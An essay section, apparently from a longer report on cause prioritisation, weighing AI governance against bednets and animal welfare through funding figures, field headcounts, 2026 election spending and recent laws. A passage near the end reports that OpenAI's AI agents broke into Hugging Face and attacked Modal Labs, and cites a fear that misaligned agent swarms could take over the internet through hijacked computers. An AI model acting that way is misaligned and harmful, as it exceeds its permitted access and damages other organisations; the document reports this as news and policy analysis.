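For someone who counts only people alive now, the comparison between AI governance and global health depends on how large the risk from AI is and what share of it funding can remove.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Share removed by $1 billion | Present lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.008 |

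Bednets save 0.025. At Ord's estimate of 10%, AI work therefore does better if $1 billion removes more than about 0.03% of the risk. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a particular project achieves it, whereas trials have shown that bednets prevent deaths from malaria. The table also favours AI a little, because it assumes that the catastrophe would happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, and because bednets mostly save young children, who have many years ahead of them.

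Animal welfare is harder to compare because the result depends on how much a hen's suffering matters relative to a person's death. Farmers raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, so someone who gives those animals even modest weight could prioritise animal welfare without making any claim about the distant future.

Some effective altruists now argue that short AI timelines settle the matter, because advanced AI will make work on other causes pointless. In one version of the argument, aligned AI will soon solve those problems itself. But a bednet lasts only a few years, so most of its benefit would come before even a very fast transition ended. Many problems also can't be solved by invention alone. Excellent HIV treatments already exist, but patients still die when governments stop paying for them. AI might invent cheap cultivated meat, but farming companies could also use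 AI to make factory farms more profitable and to lobby against cultivated meat.

A more pessimistic version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else will have mattered. If the chance of that is 10%, other work loses at most about a tenth of its expected value, and less if it helps people or animals before the catastrophe. It would lose most of its value only if extinction were very likely to happen very soon.

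Others think AI will change the world so unpredictably that donors should save their money until the world has settled down. But organisations lose staff and expertise when funding stops. Predictions of total transformation have also been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies remained important throughout the nuclear age. Unpredictability would also weaken the case for much of today's work on AI, since a rule written for current models may not suit later ones.

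These replies show that other causes keep much of their value, but not that they are as good as AI work. If AI governance saved 0.8 present lives per $100, it would be the better choice even if bednets lost none of their value. But AI can also make some projects in other causes more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does little good while almost nobody knows how to use them, but does much more once an AI model can explain how. Campaigns for farm animals could also matter more if they change what people ask AI to do before companies automate the farms.

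## Whether AI governance is still neglected

Comparisons between AI governance and other causes also depend on how neglected each one is. Dafoe called the field relatively neglected in 2020, and the claim was easy to believe then. Since then, the number of specialists has grown several times over, the field's largest donor has multiplied its spending, and AI companies and investors have begun to fund election campaigns.

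### How many people work on it

The usual headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical safety research and 100 on non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025, the estimates had risen to about 600 and 500. Non-technical work therefore grew about fivefold in three years, while technical research about doubled.

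McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an "intuitive guess" of how many people each had. The table of non-technical work lists 45 organisations with 489 people in total. Of these, 85 are civil servants: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. Another 30 work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mainly study harms from AI already in use. Without these two groups, about 375 people remain.

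Removing the civil servants makes sense for a donor who wants to know how many independent specialists there are. But some of those officials enforce the European Union's rules for the most powerful models, so they may well have more influence on advanced AI than most researchers. The table also has no row for Anthropic's policy staff or for RAND, a large American research organisation that works on AI policy, though it lists ten governance staff each for OpenAI and DeepMind. Under Dafoe's broad definition even 500 is far too low, so the figure supports a claim of neglect only if the scale of the problem is estimated just as narrowly.

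The growth rate is uncertain too. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years means growing by about 71% a year, but McAleese's own model of the data gives about 30%. Some of the apparent growth comes from better counting, because the newer list is more complete than the old one. But in the model, every organisation has its present staff from the year it was founded, which exaggerates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. The number of researchers who described themselves on Google Scholar as working on AI governance also rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, although some of them may only have adopted a fashionable label.

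Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the two growth rates continued for another year, the count would be between 650 and 850 people.

That is still very few by the standards of other global problems. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie points out that the United Nations climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, compared with the 45 organisations in McAleese's table. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the observers also do work unrelated to climate policy, whereas McAleese counted only organisations that specialise in AI or have staff who do. But even if only one observer in ten worked mainly on climate, there would still be almost nine times as many climate organisations as AI organisations in McAleese's table.

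### How much donors give

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor in the field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to work on AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient describes these totals as covering technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and does not mention policy, so they don't measure spending on AI governance. They probably include some governance work, because Coefficient's example grants include $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI for the public. Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant.

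Coefficient does not publish governance's share, but a second document helps to limit it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives separate figures for technical safety, and subtracting them from the totals leaves everything else:

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for AI | 168 | 351 | 2.1x |
| Technical safety | 46 | 157 | 3.4x |
| Everything else | 122 | 194 | 1.6x |

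If the total includes all of Coefficient's governance grants, those grants came to at most $194 million in 2025, or 55% of the total. The true figure must be lower, because the same row also covers security and training. If the total leaves out some policy grants, governance grants could have exceeded $194 million. Either way, most of the growth from 2024 to 2025 was in technical research.

The same may be true of 2026. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. But spending on policy is also rising. In July 2026 Coefficient hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of a Washington think tank, to build a separate team for US AI policy, while Muehlhauser's team concentrates on governance and international policy (Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing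 Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026)). Each grantmaker on the new team will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its job advertisement (Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*), so five grantmakers with $30 million each would allocate $150 million a year.

If returns are logarithmic, a dollar added after the sixfold rise from $168 million to $1 billion would do about a sixth as much good as one added in 2024. The rise itself would still do a lot of good, as much as an increase from $28 million to $168 million, but at six times the cost.

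A fall of that size changes the conclusion for some donors. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI work saved 0.8 lives of people alive today per $100 if the risk of catastrophe was 10%, and 0.08 if it was 1%. If those figures were right for 2024, dividing them by six gives 0.13 and 0.013, while bednets save 0.025. A donor who thinks the risk is 10% should still prefer AI, but one who thinks it is 1% should now switch to bednets, even if only the amount other people give has changed.

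For governance alone, the fall is probably smaller. If the "everything else" row is a fair guide, governance spending rose 1.6-fold by 2025, so the next dollar was worth 63% of what it had been. If that row kept its 55% share of $1 billion in 2026, it would have grown 4.5-fold since 2024, and the next dollar would be worth 22% of what it was then. The field's growth also depends on other donors. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 to reducing catastrophic risks and described advocacy on US policy as underfunded. If such donors increased their giving more slowly than Coefficient did, the whole field grew less than sixfold.

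The calculation also assumes that the problem has stayed the same. Coefficient is giving more partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. If a treaty has to be ready in five years instead of twenty, work on it today may be more valuable despite the larger budgets. Coefficient also argues that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

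According to its letter, Coefficient has usually tried to equalise the value of the next dollar across its causes. If it succeeded, a small donor with the same values would have no reason to prefer AI governance to the other causes. But nobody can measure that value precisely, and Coefficient argues in the letter that with larger budgets it should spend less time on such comparisons and more on creating new organisations.

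People may now be scarcer than money. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to run them. Yet many people want to enter the field. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began in 2019 with five fellows and a $250,000 grant. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. The shortage must therefore be of people with enough experience to found an organisation or supervise others. For them, the field may be about as neglected as it was before the money arrived, but new graduates face much more competition than in 2020.

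Donors concerned with present-day harms have much smaller budgets. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund gave €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals for a programme on holding people accountable for misusing AI. Three quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations. By money alone, this work is far more neglected than work on catastrophic risk, although governments and universities also pay for research on bias and privacy.

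### Money for and against regulation

In 2026 two rival networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums in federal races, fought over AI in the American congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to a Scripps News (2026) report published after the June primaries, Leading the Future had $125 million and Public First had $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

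NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that by the end, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. The writer Molly White's tracker shows only $79 million for House and Senate races. Part of the difference is the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

The largest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Opposing advertisements attacked Bores for taking help from technology billionaires, including the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, while Public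 First's praised the RAISE Act (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Bores lost 39% to 35% (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*).

The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race, because its side spent about half as much as the other and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The group could still present the result as a warning to other legislators. But the victory mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

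In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (two races were still undecided), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. The difference is weak evidence of which side was more effective, because Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, which can make win rates misleading. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, for example, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future's own record in close contests was poor. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, and Leading the Future also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

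Public First's successes included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state law on AI. But the national result had other causes too. Voters' opposition to data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

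In the formula, neglectedness depends on the resources people spend on solving a problem. Opponents' spending makes the problem harder to solve, so it belongs under tractability. Adding the two sides' political spending together (about $117 million) therefore makes the field look better funded than it is, and subtracting one from the other ($9 million) wrongly makes it look almost unfunded.

Opposition can either raise or lower the value of another dollar. Economists often model contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose advocates of a safety law have $10 million:

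| Opponents' spending | Advocates' chance of winning | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 83% | 1.3 points |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 points |
| $40 million | 20% | 1.6 points |
| $200 million | 5% | 0.5 points |

Opposition always makes advocates less likely to win, but their next dollar raises their chances most when the two sides are evenly matched. The gain also shrinks as both sides spend more. At $63 million against $54 million, another $1 million would raise the chance of winning by only 0.4 percentage points. Two sides that keep matching each other's increases can therefore spend a great deal while barely changing the balance between them.

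Real elections follow this model only loosely, as the Bores primary shows, and some campaign money has other purposes. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat hardly affects who wins, but it may get the donor a hearing later. Such access helps opponents of regulation more than its supporters, because a bill has to pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. However, candidates do not always side with their donors. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped to become governor of Florida, came out in favour of state regulations that its donors oppose.

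Whether a group's money counts as opposition also depends on what one thinks good governance would be, which headcounts and budgets can't settle. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Someone who thinks fifty different state laws would be worse than one weak federal law could count its $54 million as effort to solve the problem, while a supporter of the state laws would count it as effort to make the problem worse.

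Outside elections, industry has long had better access than its critics. Segerie cites figures for 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry attended 84, civil society 12 and academics one. Google alone attended 10. Companies do not oppose every rule, and some of these meetings may have improved the law. But the figures are a better sign of neglect than the total number of people who work on AI policy, because a field can employ thousands of people when very few of them represent the public.

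Public attention to AI is no longer scarce in the United States. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it, while 32% wanted it to continue. Yet much of the activity concerned data centres, and blocking a data centre does not settle who should audit AI models or what a treaty should require.

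### What remains neglected within the field

The growth has been uneven. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community devote ten to a hundred times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing a small group from using AI to take extreme power. If the same ratio holds for McAleese's total of about 1,100 people, between 11 and 110 people work on power concentration. If the two problems were equally large and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, the next dollar would do ten to a hundred times as much good on power concentration as on AI safety.

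That is a rough guess by someone who works on the subject, and it covers only two communities. Lawyers and campaigners who defend elections, courts and civilian control of armies also make coups less likely, even if they never think about AI. Some safety work also helps with both problems. Hutchinson's example is protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, who might report a dangerous model or an executive's attempt to secretly control one. Counting this indirect effort would narrow the gap, though few people defending courts are likely to check AI models for secret loyalties.

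In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill extends the argument to a longer list of problems, including AI-driven persuasion, gradual disempowerment, the character that companies give their models, the welfare and legal rights of AI systems, the use of AI to improve human decisions, and the governance of space. He thinks one more person will generally do more good in one of these areas than in technical safety or safety-related governance. Technical safety researchers have fellowships to train them, and some employers offer new recruits around $1 million a year including shares. Public campaigners earn much less and get a lot more abuse, and for many of the other problems on the list there is almost no training.

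MacAskill's main reservation is that these areas have too few organisations to absorb many people yet. He compares them to AI takeover and biological risk around 2014, and expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch later. This is the worry, raised earlier, that a cause can be too neglected. The history of MATS suggests that a small early grant can help to overcome this problem, but a donor picked that example after it had succeeded, so it does not show how often such grants fail.

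A stronger objection is that some of these problems may not be solvable in time. Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, set aside AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds, seeing no way to solve either problem before transformative AI arrived. That seems too pessimistic about coups, since Davidson and colleagues list specific safeguards that companies and armies could adopt. It is more convincing about digital minds, since people do not yet agree on what would count as a solution. MacAskill also grants that his argument will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because reducing that risk would then matter far more than anything else on the list.

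Some of the field's leaders share MacAskill's priorities. At a summit on existential security in February 2026, he asked participants where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. The effect of AI on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, followed by biological risk, AI character, and AI wellbeing and rights. Acausal trade, a theoretical kind of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, came eighth, and space governance came last.

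Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical. The survey is still useful because it asked where one additional person should work, which is what matters when judging neglect. Respondents could therefore rank power concentration above misalignment without thinking it the greater danger. Neglect alone doesn't make an area a priority, however. Hardly anyone works on space governance, yet these respondents ranked almost every other area above it.

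The field is also imbalanced between research and advocacy. Segerie says that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, meaning someone who tries to persuade officials or the public. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate of three to one, based on LinkedIn data. If Segerie's US ratio held for all of McAleese's 500 people, about 110 would be advocates. Segerie would prefer a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. Reaching one to one without hiring anyone would mean moving about 140 researchers into advocacy.

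Segerie runs a think tank that does this kind of work, and Green-Lowe led an advocacy group in Washington, so both have an interest in the conclusion. The ratio is also hard to interpret, because a researcher who spends a month on a report and then a week explaining it to congressional staff does both jobs but has only one job title on LinkedIn. There is also no reason to think that the best ratio is one to one. Some donors have avoided advocacy because they fear it will backfire, for instance by turning AI safety into a partisan issue, so part of the neglect may be deliberate.

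The election campaign has also shifted the balance of funding towards advocacy. A summary of Dickens's report, written before the campaign, estimated that work on putting safety proposals into practice got less than 10% as much funding as research. Public First's $63 million, which is advocacy in a broad sense, alone equals 18% of everything Coefficient committed to AI in 2025.

But super PACs mostly pay for advertisements about candidates, many of which do not mention AI. Segerie is concerned with the 100 to 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists who most influence AI policy worldwide. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He knows of fewer than five AI safety organisations that work on the United Nations even part-time, and thinks perhaps five people in France regularly meet policymakers and journalists to discuss these dangers.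 The field is still extremely neglected for a French speaker who is good at explaining AI to ministers.

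## Whether work on governance can change the outcome

The sixth premise of the case for AI governance is that more work would improve decisions about AI. Explaining AI to French ministers, for example, is worthwhile only if some of them then decide differently. This premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the advice it got.

### From research to decisions

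Dafoe describes how research leads to results with an "asset-decision model". Research first produces assets, which later help someone with power, such as a chief executive or a diplomat, make an important decision well. These assets include written solutions, a shared view of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers whom the people in charge already trust.

Under what Dafoe calls the product model, a funder pays for written answers to specific questions. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what success would look like. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from what research does for the people involved, who learn the subject, gain authority, train junior colleagues and move into jobs close to the decisions. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. His estimate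 for AI safety research is lower but still more than half.

If the 80% figure is right, a funder who judges an institute only by its papers counts only a fifth of its value. A paper that no official reads may still have been worth funding if its author goes on to advise a minister. Dafoe still thinks researchers should aim for good papers, much as governments award science grants on merit even though they justify the spending by the skilled workforce it creates.

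The estimate is a personal judgement. It also suits research institutes, including the one Dafoe led, because it lets them count a paper as useful training even if nobody reads it. The estimate would be too high if most trainees left the field, if they would have reached the same posts anyway, or if they made the same decisions in those posts as anyone else would have.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. But in 2025 the institute took 81 fellows from 18,000 applications, about one in 220, and people that competitive might well have found such jobs without the fellowship. GovAI could check this by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If half of them also worked in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would have raised the share by about ten percentage points.

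It is much harder to measure whether alumni make different decisions than others would in their positions, so the evidence consists of individual careers. Jade Leung, who worked closely with Dafoe, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful models. These positions are influential, but if Leung and Anderljung had not taken them, other people would have, and those people might have been just as worried about catastrophic risk.

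The code of practice also suggests that the 80% has fallen since 2020. Dafoe says in a footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems become more urgent and need a written solution. Legislators now need definitions, thresholds and audit standards, and a well-drafted clause can go straight into a law.

### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example is the effort to bring nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched how they might affect world politics. This helped the physicist Leo Szilard see, long before any bomb existed, that the world would need some form of global control to avoid an arms race. But diplomats in 1946 could not have worked out what to propose from Wells's ideas, because by then the negotiations depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe, the technical details of bomb-making,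 the rules of the United Nations and the personalities of a few powerful people.

The most serious plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, so that a country could build a bomb only by openly seizing one. Dafoe thinks the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost stopped it. He had also persuaded many officials that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, and they could not check this because he controlled the information about uranium supplies. The financier Bernard Baruch then added automatic punishments that no country could veto and presented the plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected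 it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Dafoe therefore predicts that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail. Planning is still useful because it produces experts who can adapt when the time comes, provided they have trusted access to the decision-makers.

The history supports the warning about blueprints better than it supports the hope placed in experts. In 1946 experts had access and wrote a good plan, but international control still failed. It is unclear from this one case whether Stalin would have rejected any plan that put foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. If so, a better negotiator than Baruch would have made no difference. If Stalin might have accepted milder terms, then choosing Baruch was a disastrous mistake, and one more adviser whom Truman listened to could have helped a great deal.

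The 1946 episode does show that experts' work can determine whether leaders have a workable plan when they want one. Part of the idea also survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Judging the 1946 work by that year's vote would therefore have missed some of its value.

### When competition undoes a decision

Dafoe's earlier academic work gives another reason for doubt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argues that people's efforts do not fully determine history, because a system sometimes resists change as strongly as people push for it. Dafoe's example is Japan, which gave up firearms for about 200 years. In Dafoe's account, the shoguns brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannons,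 and within a few decades Japan had industrialised and rearmed. In Dafoe's view, a new technology only makes change possible, while military and economic competition forces societies to change.

By this reasoning, restraint by one company or country will probably not last, and the most useful governance work either reduces competition or binds every serious competitor. But Japan's decision held for two centuries, because the sea kept its rivals away. An AI rule meant to get the world safely through a few dangerous years needs to last only a fraction of that time.

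### What the laws have changed

The European Union would have had an AI Act without any AI governance specialists. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 largely as a product safety law, with duties for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. Specialists are more likely to have influenced the later rules on general-purpose models. France first proposed covering these models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links the reversal to Mistral, a French company co-founded by a former minister who warned that the Act could kill it.

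According to Segerie's figures, industry dominated senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. This access may have weakened the text, but the rules survived.

Segerie thinks the Act might lead to no meaningful penalties even where companies plainly break it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, a delay of 12 to 16 months. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, so the delay matters more for harms like biased hiring software than for the risk of an AI takeover. Still, legislators loosened the Act before much of it took effect, which weakens the case for counting a law as a lasting achievement.

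California's SB 53 fits the asset-decision model unusually well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, which drew on their report. The law requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that the company could accept it.

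SB 53's effect on what companies do is probably modest, because the leading ones already published safety policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that companies might stop publishing them as models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The law is therefore mainly useful for keeping companies from abandoning the practice. Even that benefit is uncertain, as the commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

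New York's RAISE Act changed less than it would have if California's SB 53 had not already applied to the same companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Its most concrete addition is a shorter reporting deadline: developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also serves as a backup in case a court or a future governor weakens the Californian law.

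The two state laws might not exist if Congress had passed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans put into President Trump's 2025 tax bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Stopping it arguably mattered more than either law, but AI governance specialists can claim only a little of the credit, because state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Given that margin, the ban might have failed without the specialists, although the final vote is weak evidence of how close the earlier negotiations were.

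The dispute now concerns what the states would get in return for having their laws overridden. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would override some state laws, with exceptions. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses (amuseonx, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Senate negotiators from both parties want the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models and companies to be able to challenge a block in court, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

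By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of this. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The Democratic majority makes a law more likely, but Trump can veto it, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out.

Segerie counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, which looks small beside these efforts. But the Senate negotiators include the majority leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee chair, Ted Cruz, who together can do more for a bill than 40 other members. People who talk about a danger also won't necessarily give anything up to prevent it. Segerie expects almost nothing from a single meeting with an official, and cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known,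 shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

### What happened to the safety institutes

It is less likely that the government AI safety institutes would have been created anyway. In early 2023, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the first institute. The United States followed in November, and Japan, Canada and South Korea later announced their own. No existing agency was already testing the most powerful models for catastrophic risks, and the British institute drew its staff partly from the small group of people who had been thinking about such tests for years.

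Political support for AI safety then weakened. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain soon renamed its body the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. That June the G7 governments published a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the retreat to the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying and the growing profits from AI.

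Both institutes survived a change of government, which many new agencies do not, and they still had staff who knew how to test models when interest returned. But two years of work on international declarations had apparently done little to stop governments from changing their minds once the incentives changed.

### The push to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it also disclosed an attack on a second company, Modal Labs. The declarations had not made OpenAI pause its own training, but Sam Altman said this incident had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

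A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi).

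In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable agents, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

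On 29 September Trump unveiled a voluntary accord, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Nobody can enforce the accord, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method.

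This sequence is the best recent evidence for Dafoe's model. Researchers had spent years working out what outside evaluators should do, and METR was ready to do it when politicians and executives suddenly wanted a measure they could cite. Without that preparation, the companies might still have promised audits, which are ordinary practice in banking, but few people would have been able to carry them out. The sequence is weaker evidence that the audits will reduce the danger.

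Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, moved from promises to legislation. Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* spells out. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

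Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exception for safety work. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

How much a wait achieves depends on how fast AI is building AI. Suppose, as a simplification, that the wait is simply added to the time needed to build each generation of models:

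| Time to build one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
| 90 days | 104 days (16% longer) | 180 days (100% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (300% longer) |

Anthropic's own wait would therefore hardly slow development at a pace of two model generations a year, but the proposed legal wait would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep using its older models during the wait.

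Critics on one side think this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would run out of time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The main disagreement is over the second reason, since someone who shares Lifland's doubts about alignment has much less to gain from building powerful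 AI before China does.

Many American voters seem closer to Lifland's view, since a majority in the CNBC survey favoured a pause. But the question tied the pause to new rules from Congress, so some respondents may have wanted the rules more than the pause. In July, Segerie found that AI barely appeared when pollsters asked people which issues mattered most. The campaign has probably changed that somewhat, but legislators have little to fear from voters who favour a pause if those voters choose candidates based on other issues, such as food prices.

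### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Since 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. He calls the proposed system of pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicts that it would slow American companies so much that China would win (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

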